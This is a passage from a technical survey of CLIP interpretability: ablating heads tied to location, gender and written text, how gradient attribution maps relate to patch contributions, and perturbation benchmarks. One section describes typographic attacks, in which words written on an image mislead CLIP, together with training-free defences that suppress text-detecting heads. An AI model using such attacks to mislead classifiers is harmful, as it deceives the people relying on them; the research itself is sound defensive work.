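Ablating heads tests whether their apparent roles affect CLIP's predictions. In the Waterbirds photographs, the water or land background often misleads CLIP. If some heads specialize in places, removing their contributions should reduce these errors. Gandelsman and colleagues read the TextSpan lists, marked by hand the heads that seemed to encode geography or the type of location, and mean-ablated those heads' direct contributions. The table gives zero-shot accuracy before and after ablation. The last column gives the worst group's accuracy after ablating ten random heads instead, in the best of five trials.

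| Model | Water bird on water | Water bird on land | Land bird on water | Land bird on land | Worst group, best random trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 86.1 → 80.5 | 63.5 → 81.6 | 45.6 → 57.5 | 96.1 → 94.3 | 52.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | 93.1 → 92.1 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 94.8 → 94.9 | 57.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | 69.8 → 62.3 | 37.2 → 43.3 | 71.0 → 87.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 | 37.0 |

The best-known result is for ViT-L/14, where worst-group accuracy rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. But using random heads instead also raised it by ten points in the best of five trials. For ViT-B/16, the location heads beat the best random trial by only 5.2 points, and for ViT-H/14, worst-group accuracy rose by about six points in total. Overall accuracy improved for all three models, including from 73.1% to 84.2% for ViT-L/14.

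Accuracy on all four groups is more informative than accuracy on the worst group alone. An ablation could raise accuracy on land birds just by making the model predict "land bird" more often, but accuracy on water birds would then fall. In ViT-L/14, accuracy improved on both groups with a misleading background and barely changed on the other two. This pattern is hard to explain unless the removed contributions carried information about the background.

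After the ablation, ViT-H/14 also depended less on the background. For water birds, the accuracy advantage of a water background fell from 32.6 points to 19.0, and for land birds, the advantage of a land background fell from 25.4 points to 10.1. Accuracy on the worst group rose little because that group consists of water birds, and the model also became more likely to answer "land bird".

The test therefore supports a claim about the ablated heads as a group. It doesn't show that each of them encodes location, that they encode nothing else, or that the remaining heads don't encode location. Gandelsman and colleagues also don't state how many location heads they ablated, so the control of ten random heads may be too large or too small for a fair comparison. They don't report matching the random heads by layer either. Because the ablation edits only the terms of the final sum, it doesn't measure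 how these heads affect later layers.

Gentile and colleagues repeated the ViT-L/14 test, setting the heads to zero instead of their average, and worst-group accuracy rose from 47.9% to 68.0%. Zeroing the heads therefore also helps, though somewhat less than averaging them.

### Heads without a single role

Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that many lists have no theme. They suggest that the head may not correspond to any coherent property, that the pool may lack a description of the property, or that several heads may have a coherent role only together.

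TextSpan's output cannot show whether a head does several unrelated things or has one clear function that no candidate description covers. Either kind of head would produce a list like the one for L20H5, which includes Samoa, nostalgia and the letter K. The output also depends on the choice of images, because the algorithm relies on variance and cannot find a property that hardly varies in the photographs it is given.

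Any method that labels one head at a time has trouble with heads that act jointly. Suppose two heads both vary with colour and shape, but when they are summed, their colour parts add up and their shape parts cancel. TextSpan would list colours and shapes for each head, although their sum gives the classifier only colour information. Ablating either head would make the problem worse by exposing the other head's shape signal.

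Bu and Gandelsman point out that a network has few heads compared with the number of concepts CLIP learns, so each head has to encode several. This suggests looking for roles in units smaller than a head.

### Singular vectors and neuron-head pairs

Gentile and colleagues use singular value decomposition to obtain output directions, then describe each one as a weighted sum of a few concepts from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday concepts. Their method uses only the model's weights, not images. Choosing concepts only for accurate reconstruction produces an incoherent list. Taking the concepts nearest to the direction produces a coherent list but leaves much of the direction unexplained. To balance accuracy and coherence, their algorithm scores a candidate higher if it resembles the concepts already chosen.

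The results agree well with TextSpan for several heads. The first direction of L22H7, the seasons head, corresponds to late December, winter clothes and bare trees. TextSpan's list for L20H4 describes pairs, trios and larger groups of people, and the head's first direction corresponds to things in twos, such as two girls, comedy duos and a double pack. One direction of L21H11, a head for places, combines surfing with San Diego and Catalina Island. Gentile and colleagues selected these examples, but the agreement is still good evidence that these heads have real themes, because the two methods use different vocabularies and only one of them uses images.

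The finer units also allow more selective editing. On Waterbirds, Gentile and colleagues had a language model pick out the directions related to backgrounds and set their singular values to zero. Accuracy on the worst group reached 70.6%, compared with 68.0% for removing whole heads. Removing the same number of singular values at random lowered it to 45.1% on average over five runs. Strengthening task-relevant directions helped only slightly, raising accuracy from 76.5% to 77.5% on a flower dataset and by less than a point on aircraft and textures.

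The method uses no data, so a direction with a large singular value may be rare in photographs. Even 50 concepts per vector don't reconstruct every direction fully, and Gentile and colleagues suspect that some directions carry no nameable content. Still, replacing the last layer's directions with their reconstructions hardly affected classification.

For CLIP's convolutional encoders, Bu and Gandelsman label neuron-head pairs instead of whole heads. Whole heads are hard to label in these encoders. For example, TextSpan describes one head of RN50x16 as "slr", "vantage", "jetta" and another as "musicians", "motorcycles", "archery". All the heads belong to a single attention-pooling layer, which may let them specialize less than heads in the last four layers of a transformer.

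A neuron-head pair needs only one description because its direction is fixed. Neuron 624 responds most to butterflies, and its pairing with head 21 responds most to clothing with butterflies on it. In general, the top images for a pair look like those for its neuron and unlike those for its head. A head in this network seems to narrow what a neuron detects, without having a recognizable subject of its own.

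The contributions are also concentrated. When Bu and Gandelsman kept a fixed fifth of the pairs and averaged the rest, ImageNet accuracy fell by only about 5%. Accuracy was nearly 38% lower when they kept the top tenth of whole neurons than when they kept the top tenth of pairs.

The pairs don't solve the labelling problem, though. Some still respond to unrelated images, and the words can fail to describe what the images show. One pair that responds to pictures of people has "cnn" as its strongest word, followed by "cto" with a negative weight.

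### Heads tied to gender

Yasser and colleagues looked for heads that lead CLIP to predict a person's profession from their gender. They used ViT-L/14 and 25,416 photographs of people in 42 professions from the FACET benchmark. The model classified 78.2% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of male doctors.

For each head and profession, they averaged the head's contributions over the images and compared the average with texts describing that profession, gender or age. They flagged heads that favoured one demographic description over the others and also aligned somewhat with the profession. As a separate check, they added 42 professions and six demographic groups to TextSpan's pool, so that "woman" or "male" competed with thousands of ordinary descriptions.

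Four heads passed the test for gender. Mean-ablating them lowered the average Cramér's $V$ from 0.381 to 0.362. This measure is 0 when the predicted profession is unrelated to gender and 1 when the association is perfect. Accuracy rose from 64.30% to 64.72%. Yasser and colleagues also ablated ten random sets of four heads from the same layers, which is a tighter control than the one on Waterbirds, and $V$ stayed at 0.381 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.002.

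Nearly all of the effect came from L23H4. Ablating it alone raised the share of female doctors whom the model classified as doctors from 13.4% to 26.3%, and its extended TextSpan list includes "A photo of a woman". Of the other three heads, L21H2, whose original list begins with a woman and a man, had a small effect on the doctor class, and L22H14, whose list begins with silver and with light and shadow, had practically none. In this small sample, the TextSpan labels predicted the result of ablation better than the flagging procedure did.

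The size of the global effect should be treated with some caution, because Yasser and colleagues chose their two thresholds on the same images they used for the final result. From 2,400 combinations, they picked the one with the lowest $V$ that didn't reduce accuracy. They argue that the random control guards against circularity, but they didn't tune the random sets. A fairer comparison would have used the best of many random sets. This objection applies less to the result for L23H4, since that one head produced a large change in two different professions.

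Removing the signal didn't make the classifier neutral. Accuracy for nurses fell by 5.4 points, because the same heads had been pushing images towards "nurse" whether or not that label was correct. The method found almost nothing for age, where ablating three heads changed $V$ from 0.224 to 0.222. The bias grew slightly for security guards, the class with the largest age gap. The information about age may be spread over many heads, or the age descriptions may be poor.

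### Heads that respond to written text

CLIP can mistake a cat for a goose if someone writes "Goose" across the picture. TextSpan had already found heads whose descriptions were lists of letters. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) look for every head that matters for this failure. They add text to an image at a known position, draw random directions in a head's output space, and measure how much of the head's response along each direction comes from the patches with the text. They average this over many directions and images to score each head, then select the heads that score at least one standard deviation above the average for their layer.

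The intervention redirects all of the class token's attention in the selected heads from the patches to the class token itself. On RTA-100, a set of images with misleading words, this raised the accuracy of five CLIP models by 12 to 23 points. For ViT-H/14, accuracy rose from 53.4% to 76.2%, and the share of images classified as the written word fell from 42.0% to 14.4%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 1% for all five models. Because the intervention takes place inside the network, it also changes the input to later layers, unlike the Waterbirds ablation.

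The same group's *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) instead finds such heads by training a separate dictionary of features for each head and checking how similar the images that activate each feature are. Images that share an object tend to have similar CLIP embeddings, but images that share only the presence of writing, such as a book cover and a watermarked landscape, do not. A head whose features activate on dissimilar images therefore probably responds to text.

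This paper also has the most thorough random control of any work on head roles. For each model, Liu and colleagues drew 20 random sets, each with as many late-layer heads as their own selection. For ViT-L/14, the change in accuracy on images with added text ranged from a loss of 45.3 points to a gain of 11.7 and averaged close to zero. The selected heads gained between 12.8 and 23.3 points depending on the model and beat the best random set for every model, though by only 0.2 points for the largest.

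Given that spread, the best of five random draws is a strict baseline for the Waterbirds experiment, but it is weak evidence of how a typical random set would perform. The spread also means that a ten-point gain after ablating some heads does not prove that those heads have a role.

A head's label can overstate what the head does. When Liu and colleagues replaced the words with scrambled letter shapes and scored the heads again, the ranking was almost the same for ViT-B/16 (a rank correlation of 0.978) and similar for ViT-H/14 (0.794). The heads therefore detect the look of writing and need not read it. TextSpan couldn't have revealed this with a pool that has many letters but no description of illegible script. In ViT-B/16, plain borders without any writing also gave a partly useful ranking, so some of its text heads may respond to borders rather than writing.

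Heads also seem to have overlapping roles. In ViT-B/16, one head detected the word "cauliflower" on a picture of a boar but missed "pot" on a picture of a melon, while another detected all of "pot" but only part of "cauliflower". This fits the suggestion that some roles belong to groups of heads, which ablating a single head could easily fail to reveal.

### Starting from a concept

TextSpan starts from a head and finds texts that describe it. When several heads share a property, it can be more useful to start from the property and rank the heads. Balasubramanian and colleagues do this for encoders other than CLIP by scoring how important each component is to a given feature.

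*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to models that generate text. It uses simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit, a method related to TextSpan that also picks one direction at a time but refits all the coefficients after each choice. The candidate directions are those the model uses to produce its output words. To rank heads for a concept such as colour, the paper restricts the candidates to the directions for colour words and measures how much of each head's variance they explain.

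In Mistral-7B, a language model, reversing the sign of at least eight of the heads that ranked highest for country names (about 0.8% of all heads) made answers that name a country noticeably worse, while other answers declined more slowly. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which describes images, reversing 16 heads removed almost all colour words from captions, while a standard measure of caption quality stayed above 80% of its original value. Multiplying the outputs of 32 such heads by five increased the number of colour words by more than 60%. Changing random heads from the same layers had much weaker effects.

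The choice of heads also carried over between related tasks. The heads selected for a dataset of handwritten digits overlapped with those for a dataset of house numbers, and reversing either set of heads impaired recognition of traffic signs, many of which contain numbers.

These heads belong to the language models, including the one inside LLaVA, so the results are not direct evidence about CLIP's image encoder. They do show that specialized heads occur in networks trained with a different objective from CLIP's. Basile and colleagues warn that an incomplete or noisy word list can lead to selecting the wrong heads. TextSpan has the same weakness with its pool of descriptions.

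## How gradient-based attention maps relate to patch contributions

Relevance propagation multiplies attention weights by gradients, while head-wise decomposition adds up vectors without using gradients. In CLIP's last layer, however, the two calculations are nearly the same. Both take the vector that an attention head moves from a patch into the class token and measure how far it points in some direction. They differ in the direction they use and in how they treat negative values.

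### The last-layer derivation

Let $x$ be the class token's state just after the attention block of the last layer. It equals the state before the block plus everything the heads moved into it:

$$x = z_0^{L-1} + \sum_{h,i} \alpha_{h,i}\,W_h u_i$$

The derivation treats the attention weights after the softmax as free variables, so that one can change while the others stay the same. The class token's weights affect the score only through $x$. By the chain rule,

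$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial \alpha_{h,i}} = \delta \cdot (W_h u_i), \qquad \delta = \frac{\partial s}{\partial x}$$

Multiplying both sides by the attention weight gives

$$\alpha_{h,i}\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial \alpha_{h,i}} = \delta \cdot m_{h,i}$$

where $m_{h,i} = \alpha_{h,i} W_h u_i$ is the vector that head $h$ moves from patch $i$. The left side is the product that relevance propagation clips and averages over heads. The patch contribution uses the same vector. Its part of the score, leaving out the constant from the final layer normalization, is

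$$d \cdot m_{h,i}, \qquad d = \frac{P_g^{\top}\,\hat t}{\|v\|}$$

Several papers state parts of this link. Cui and Fan (2026), in *Debunking Grad-ECLIP*, derive the formula for the gradient with respect to an attention weight. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) uses the same formula to study training, where it gives the benefit of shifting a little more attention to a token. For language models, *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) shows that, ignoring paths through later layers, a head's direct contribution from one source token to the correct next word is the leading part of a gradient. The rest of the gradient concerns competing words. None of these papers applies the result to CLIP's patch contributions, but doing so is straightforward because the gradient and the patch contribution both contain $m_{h,i}$.

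### How the two directions differ

Written out in full, the gradient at the class token is

$$\delta = \frac{1}{\|v\|}\,(I + J)^{\top} N^{\top} P^{\top}(\hat t - s\,\hat v)$$

where $J$ contains the derivatives of the last MLP block and $N$ those of the final layer normalization. Setting $J$ to zero, holding the normalization statistics fixed and dropping $s\,\hat v$ turns $\delta$ into $d$.

The last MLP processes the class token after attention has added patch content to it, so a patch can also raise the image-text score by changing the MLP's output. The gradient includes this indirect effect, though only as an estimate based on small changes. The patch heatmap omits it because the decomposition keeps the MLP's output as a separate term.

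Layer normalization matters less. The decomposition treats its standard deviation as constant and the gradient doesn't, but the cosine similarity cancels most of that difference.

The cosine causes a larger difference. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, work it out for CLIP's final class token. They split the token with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few learned directions, and multiply each component's activation by its gradient. If the normalization's bias is small, the result for a component that adds $c$ to the image embedding is

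$$\frac{\hat t\cdot c - s\,(\hat v\cdot c)}{\|v\|}$$

The first part is the direct contribution. The second is a correction that grows with the score and with the component's alignment with the image embedding. It is included because the same cosine requires a larger inner product when the embedding is longer.

In an earlier example, the image embedding was $(3,4)$, the text embedding was $(1,0)$ and one head contributed $(0,3)$. The head's direct contribution to the score is zero, but removing the head raises the score from 0.6 to about 0.95. The formula above gives $(0 - 0.6 \times 2.4)/5 = -0.29$, which has the right sign and is fairly close to the true effect of −0.35. The gradient therefore describes the head's influence better than the decomposition does here.

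Over all the terms that make up the image embedding, the direct contributions sum to $s$, and so do the corrections. Subtracting the corrections therefore gives gradient-based values that sum to zero, because making every term 1% larger would lengthen the embedding without changing the cosine. Since they sum to zero, the gradient-based values can't be shares of the score, even before clipping. They show which terms turn the embedding towards the text and which turn it away.

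This resembles the average-heatmap subtraction of Gandelsman and colleagues, which replaces $\hat t$ with $\hat t - \bar t$. Their subtraction removes what the class texts share, while the cosine's gradient removes the part of $\hat t$ that lies along the image embedding. When two texts are compared, the correction shrinks to $(s_1 - s_2)\,\hat v$, which is close to zero if the texts have similar scores. The two calculations should therefore agree best on difference maps. They should also agree well for CLIP's convolutional encoders, where no MLP or layer normalization follows the attention pooling and the cosine is the only source of difference.

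Both calculations ignore the softmax, which makes the attention weights sum to one, so more attention to one patch means less for the others. Ali and colleagues show that the full gradient for a token has one part that runs through its value and another through the attention weights. The second part compares the token with the attention-weighted average of all tokens. Suppose a head splits its attention equally between two patches, whose attention weights have gradients of 0.5 and 0.3. Attention times gradient gives 0.25 and 0.15, both positive. The gradients with respect to the query-key scores, before the softmax, are 0.05 and −0.05, because more attention to the second patch would take some away from the first, which has the larger gradient. A patch can therefore have a positive contribution even though the image-text score would rise if the head attended to it less.

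### Earlier layers

In earlier layers, the two calculations differ because attention times gradient includes both the direct contribution and, to first order, the indirect effects through all later layers. In the earlier example, a head in layer 5 adds 0.02 directly and makes a head in layer 11 add 0.05 instead of 0.01. The decomposition gives the two heads 0.02 and 0.05, a total of 0.07. If the layer 11 head responds linearly, attention times gradient gives them 0.06 and 0.05, which counts the 0.04 increase twice.

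The two methods also treat attention between patch tokens differently. This attention contributes nothing directly to the score because it doesn't write to the class token, but its gradients are not zero. Relevance propagation uses these gradients to trace content back to the patches it came from, while the decomposition assigns the content to the token that held it when the class token attended to that token.

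Restricting both methods to the last layer removes these differences. *Attention Prompting on Image for Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) adds up each patch's direct influence on the CLIP score from a chosen layer onwards. If the sum starts at the last layer, the result is the closest counterpart to relevance propagation with its default start layer.

### How clipping changes the ranking

Even in the last layer, relevance propagation and the decomposition can rank patches differently, because Chefer and colleagues set negative products to zero before averaging over heads. Suppose two heads have the following products of attention and gradient for two patches:

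| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Signed sum | Mean after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 0.30 | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Patch B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Patch B supports the text twice as strongly as patch A by the signed sum, but patch A is three times as bright as patch B after clipping. The reversal comes from clipping, since averaging instead of adding only divides every patch's total by the number of heads.

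Clipping favours patches on which the heads disagree, because evidence against the text no longer offsets evidence for it. In a layer with 12 heads, a patch that gets 0.1 from six heads and −0.1 from the other six has the same clipped mean, 0.05, as a patch that gets 0.05 from all twelve, although the first patch's signed sum is 0 and the second's is 0.6. A patch with a large attention weight in many heads can therefore look relevant to almost any text, which may be one cause of the bright background squares in these maps.

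Clipping after adding the heads would avoid the reversal, because it would change only patches whose total is negative. However, a reversed ranking doesn't prove that clipping makes image maps worse. When Bousselham and colleagues included a growing share of the negative gradients in their maps, the perturbation results got worse at every step. The signed sum better estimates a patch's total effect in the last layer, but a map that uses it can still do worse in tests that mask whole regions of the image.

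### LeGrad

Attention times gradient combines the attention weight, the value vector and the gradient at the class token. The gradient with respect to the attention weight already includes the last two. LeGrad (Bousselham et al.) uses this gradient without multiplying it by the attention weight.

LeGrad also replaces the CLIP score with a separate score for every layer. It averages all the tokens that leave layer $l$, including the class token, and takes the inner product with the text:

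$$\bar z^l = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=0}^{n} z_i^l, \qquad s^l = \hat t\cdot \bar z^l$$

The formula omits the projection into the space shared with text, which an implementation has to supply because tokens and text embeddings can have different lengths. LeGrad then differentiates $s^l$ with respect to the attention weights of the same layer, sets negative gradients to zero and averages over the $H$ heads and all receiving tokens $q$:

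$$E_i^l = \frac{1}{H(n+1)}\sum_{h}\sum_{q}\left(\frac{\partial s^l}{\partial A^l_{h,q,i}}\right)^{+}, \qquad \mathrm{map}_i = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l} E_i^l$$

Here $A^l_{h,q,i}$ is the attention weight from token $q$ to token $i$ in head $h$. Finally, the method drops the class token's entry and rescales the map to run from 0 to 1.

Leaving aside the MLP and normalization, the gradient inside the brackets is

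$$\frac{1}{n+1}\;\hat t\cdot (P\,W_h^l u_i^l)$$

which is the same for every receiving token. This is the formula for a direct contribution with the attention weight missing. LeGrad therefore measures, roughly, how well the content that each head could take from a patch would fit the text, and ignores how much the head took.

One advantage of this choice is that a patch with almost no attention can still appear, so the maps are less sparse than those of relevance propagation. Another is that tokens with a large attention weight but a small gradient get low values. Gradients are also easy to average over layers. When Bousselham and colleagues averaged gradient-weighted activation maps in the same way, the maps improved only slightly, which they attribute to activation values having different ranges in different layers. LeGrad's gradients probably vary less between layers, because the vectors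 $u_i^l$ have just passed through a layer normalization.

But LeGrad no longer explains the CLIP score. CLIP computes its image embedding from the class token alone, while $s^l$ uses the average of all tokens. In the last layer, this average consists almost entirely of patch outputs that CLIP discards. In earlier layers, $s^l$ compares the text with tokens that the remaining layers have not yet processed, which CLIP never does. Two images could have the same LeGrad map and very different CLIP scores.

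Bousselham and colleagues justify the gradient with a first-order expansion:

$$s(A + \Delta A) \approx s(A) + \left\langle \frac{\partial s}{\partial A},\, \Delta A\right\rangle$$

This supports reading the gradient as the effect of a small change in attention. To estimate what the existing attention contributed, one would set $\Delta A = -A$, which brings the attention weight back into the estimate. Clipped and rescaled gradients don't add up to any score, so averaging over layers doesn't mirror LRP's aim of accounting for the whole output, although the paper says it does.

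SigLIP pools its final patch tokens with an attention layer that uses a learned query. LeGrad passes the tokens of every layer through this pooling layer, which was trained only on final tokens. The inner product of the pooled vector with the text embedding gives $s^l$, which LeGrad differentiates with respect to the pooling layer's attention weights instead of the self-attention weights. The map for layer $l$ therefore depends on what the patch tokens contain at that layer, not on what that layer's self-attention moves between tokens. Bousselham and colleagues designed LeGrad for vision transformers and don't extend it to the text encoder.

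### Grad-ECLIP

Grad-ECLIP, the method by Zhao and colleagues, keeps the actual CLIP score and a form of spatial weighting. Its derivation starts from an approximate version of the additive identity, in which the image embedding is the sum of the projected attention outputs of all layers, without separate MLP terms. For a given layer, let $o$ be the attention output for the class token and $v_i$ the value vector of patch $i$. Grad-ECLIP computes

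$$H_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\lambda_i \sum_c w_c\, v_{i,c}\right), \qquad w_c = \frac{\partial s}{\partial o_c}$$

where $c$ runs over the channels. The weight $w_c$ measures how much the score depends on channel $c$, and $\lambda_i$ is the spatial weight of the patch.

If $\lambda_i$ were the softmax attention weight, this would again be attention times gradient. Cui and Fan prove that the sum over channels equals the gradient of the score with respect to the patch's attention weight. They also computed maps both ways for 1,000 ImageNet images and 1,000 MSCOCO samples and found only small numerical differences. Since each channel belongs to one attention head, the sum over channels also sums the heads' signed contributions. Grad-ECLIP clips only after this sum, so contributions of opposite sign from different heads can cancel at a patch, unlike in relevance propagation and LeGrad.

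Zhao and colleagues replace the softmax weight because it is close to zero for most patches. Their loosened weight rescales the query-key products linearly, so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1:

$$\lambda_i = \frac{q\cdot k_i - \min_j (q\cdot k_j)}{\max_j (q\cdot k_j) - \min_j (q\cdot k_j)}$$

where $q$ is the class token's query and $k_i$ the key of patch $i$. The effect is easy to see in the earlier example of a dog, where the patch on its head has an attention weight of 0.6 and a gradient of 0.1, and the patch on its back has 0.004 and 0.5. These attention weights correspond to a gap of 5 between the query-key scores. If the lowest score in the image lies 10 below that of the head, the loosened weights are 1 and 0.5. The table applies three methods' combinations to the same gradients and sets aside the other differences between them.

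| Method | Combination | Dog's head | Dog's back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation, last layer | Attention × gradient | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| LeGrad | Gradient alone | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Grad-ECLIP | Loosened attention × gradient | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The first row estimates what the patches contributed in the last layer. The other two rows show more of the dog, but they make its back brighter than its head, even though the class token received almost nothing from the back. A user who wants to locate the dog may prefer them, but they are misleading as explanations of the last layer.

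Cui and Fan illustrate this with an experiment in which only the last layer's attention map can change. They repeatedly adjusted the map to raise the score. The gradient showed where more attention would raise the score, and the map of attention times gradient improved as the score rose. The loosened weights stayed the same throughout, because Grad-ECLIP computes them from queries and keys. Cui and Fan conclude that Grad-ECLIP relies too heavily on the gradient and shows where the model should attend. The objection applies even more strongly to LeGrad, which doesn't use attention weights.

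They also point out that the loosened weights can reverse the order of patches. In the algorithm they describe, Grad-ECLIP scales queries and keys to length one before multiplying them. With $q = (1, 0)$, $k_1 = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $k_2 = (1.414, 1.414)$, the ordinary products are 0.8 and 1.414, so softmax gives the second patch more weight. After scaling, the products are 0.8 and about 0.71, and the loosened weights are 1 and 0. Zhao and colleagues' printed formula omits this scaling and can't change the order, so the reversal depends on whether the implementation scales the queries and keys.

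A more serious problem is that Grad-ECLIP changes the model. In the layer it explains, it merges all heads into one and applies a single softmax over their combined channels. Cui and Fan compared the original and modified models' scores for two images and their texts. The scores use CLIP's usual scale, which multiplies the cosine similarity by about 100.

| Model | Image A, text A | Image B, text B | Image B, text A | Image A, text B |
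|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 29.10 | 35.06 | 16.26 | 14.11 |
| CLIP with one head in the last layer | 17.55 | 17.50 | 22.53 | 15.71 |

The original model clearly separates matching from mismatched pairs, but the modified model gives its highest score to a mismatched pair. Its gradients are therefore those of a function that behaves quite differently from CLIP, at least for these examples. Cui and Fan develop competing methods and say they wrote the paper partly because reviewers kept asking for comparisons with Grad-ECLIP. Still, their point about the changed model is easy to check and doesn't depend on which maps look better.

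Their other principle, that an explanation should match the model's performance, is less convincing. A rescaled map shows only how the evidence is distributed, and even weak evidence can come mainly from the right object. A model can therefore produce a good-looking map for an image-text pair to which it gives a low score, which they find suspicious.

For the text encoder, Zhao and colleagues replace the class token with the end-of-text token and combine the last eight layers, whereas for images they use only the last layer. Combining layers brings back the double counting described above, since each layer's gradient includes effects through the later ones. For convolutional CLIP, they apply the same formula to the attention-pooling layer. SigLIP's pooling has a similar form, so a SigLIP version would use the learned query in place of the class token's query. The method does not cover models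 such as ALBEF, which add layers after the encoders to fuse image and text, because, as Zhao and colleagues explain, it assumes a linear relation between the last attention output and the final embedding.

### Attention-aware LRP

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) reintroduces the conservation rule that relevance propagation gave up, under which total relevance stays constant across layers. Its method, attention-aware LRP, uses a separate rule for each operation inside a transformer and traces relevance back to the pixels.

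In an attention head, the output is the matrix product $O = AV$ of attention weights and values. The method first divides an output's relevance among the products $A_{ji}V_{ip}$ in proportion to their size. It then gives half of each share to the attention weight and half to the value. An attention weight therefore receives

$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p A_{ji}V_{ip}\,\frac{R_{jp}}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}$$

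where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose one entry of the output is $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times (-0.25) = 0.2$ and has relevance 1. The two products get 1.5 and −0.5, so the attention weights get 0.75 and −0.25, and the values get the same. The total is still 1, and the negative evidence survives.

The relevance of the attention weights continues through the softmax to the query-key scores $e_i$:

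$$R(e_i) = e_i\left(R(\alpha_i) - \alpha_i \sum_k R(\alpha_k)\right)$$

This rule covers the competition between patches that the last-layer derivation ignores. In the example, scores of 0.405 and 0 produce attention weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The attention weights have a total relevance of 0.5, but the rule gives the scores only 0.18 and 0, and a bias term absorbs the remaining 0.32. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by arguing that softmax gives non-zero outputs even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output doesn't come from the inputs. They count the absorbed relevance as preserved, but it doesn't reach the image. How the rule divides relevance also depends on more than the attention weights. Adding 1 to both scores leaves the softmax output unchanged, but the relevances become 0.63 and −0.45.

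Attention-aware LRP treats the standard deviation in layer normalization as a constant and passes relevance through unchanged. Ali and colleagues introduced this rule because an ordinary linear approximation at the current input would lose about 99% of the relevance to the bias term. Gandelsman and colleagues also fix the normalization statistics, so the two methods are close in the last layer. Before the split into halves, the relevance of what a head takes from a patch equals its direct contribution plus a share of the relevance that returns through the last MLP. Attention-aware LRP continues back to the image, whereas the decomposition stops at the token.

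Achtibat and colleagues tested their method on language models and supervised vision transformers, so applying it to CLIP also requires a rule for the cosine. Multiplying the image embedding by its gradient would give a total relevance of zero, as shown above. Treating the length of the image embedding as a constant avoids this and makes the starting relevance equal to the score. The text encoder can use the same rules, starting from the end-of-text token. But a single total for both encoders requires a choice about how to divide the score between them. The equal-split rule for products would give half to each.

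LRP's rules take more effort to implement than a few hooks for attention weights and gradients. The documentation for Achtibat and colleagues' software library, LXT (*Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers*), covers language models and vision transformers, but users may have to add support for other architectures. The basic rule for linear layers also produces noisy maps for vision transformers, so Achtibat and colleagues use a variant that gives extra weight to positive contributions. They say that its strength, $\gamma$, still needs tuning for accurate results. This variant shifts the maps towards evidence for the text, though less abruptly than clipping does. Bakish and colleagues say that existing LRP methods for transformers also ignore positional encoding, which violates conservation.

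SigLIP's pooling layer uses the same operations, so the rules for products and softmax would apply there too. Some of the relevance would then flow to the learned query, which is the same for every image. This relevance would either end there or need an additional rule to return it to the patches.

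## Tests of faithfulness and localization against gradient-weighted activations

In perturbation tests on CLIP, relevance propagation generally ranks image regions more faithfully than Grad-CAM, and patch contributions do better still. In most localization tests, patch contributions also beat Grad-CAM, but relevance propagation sometimes falls behind it. The size of the gaps depends on how researchers adapted Grad-CAM to a transformer and how they turned the maps into outlines.

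### Perturbation tests on four model sizes

Bousselham and colleagues compared the methods on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, using OpenCLIP models of four sizes. They removed up to 90% of each image in order of relevance to the correct class and measured the area under the accuracy curve. Each cell lists the result of the negative test (higher is better), then that of the positive test (lower is better).

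| Map | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 | ViT-bigG/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 45.26 / 22.86 | 47.08 / 22.68 | 45.48 / 40.91 | 40.98 / 56.31 |
| Attention rollout | 44.36 / 23.03 | 40.46 / 29.46 | 49.37 / 32.91 | 38.44 / 48.72 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 46.97 / 20.23 | 47.14 / 23.49 | 54.42 / 29.25 | 56.56 / 31.25 |
| Relevance propagation | 49.28 / 17.70 | 50.37 / 20.14 | 56.56 / 26.16 | 58.27 / 28.45 |
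| Patch contributions | 52.81 / 14.26 | 54.42 / 16.12 | 61.91 / 19.14 | 64.95 / 21.06 |
| LeGrad | 52.27 / 13.97 | 54.48 / 15.23 | 61.72 / 18.26 | 64.67 / 20.28 |

In all eight comparisons, patch contributions outperform relevance propagation, which outperforms Grad-CAM. On ViT-B/16, each gap is about 3.5 to 5 points per test. The ranking is fairly credible because Bousselham and colleagues were promoting LeGrad and had no stake in the other methods.

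LeGrad and patch contributions are nearly tied, even though LeGrad replaces the CLIP score with its own scores for each layer. A map can evidently do well on this test without tracing the score it is supposed to explain, which is a slight problem for the test. When Bousselham and colleagues computed LeGrad's score from the last layer's tokens alone, its results on ViT-L/14 fell to 49.32 and 19.95, about the same as those of relevance propagation.

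Grad-CAM hardly works on the two largest models. Removing pixels in random order would give about the same area in both tests. On ViT-bigG/14, accuracy stays higher when the pixels Grad-CAM ranks highest are removed first (56.31) than when the lowest-ranked ones are (40.98), so its map is worse than a random ranking. A likely cause is a poor choice of layer, since layer 8 was the best choice on ViT-B/16 but may not suit a model several times as deep. The very large gaps on these two models therefore probably exaggerate the weakness of gradient-weighted activations.

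Grad-CAM is also a weak baseline. Raw attention, which uses neither gradients nor the text, does better on both tests for three of the four models. Most ImageNet photographs have one main subject, so a map of what the class token attends to can do reasonably well for any class name.

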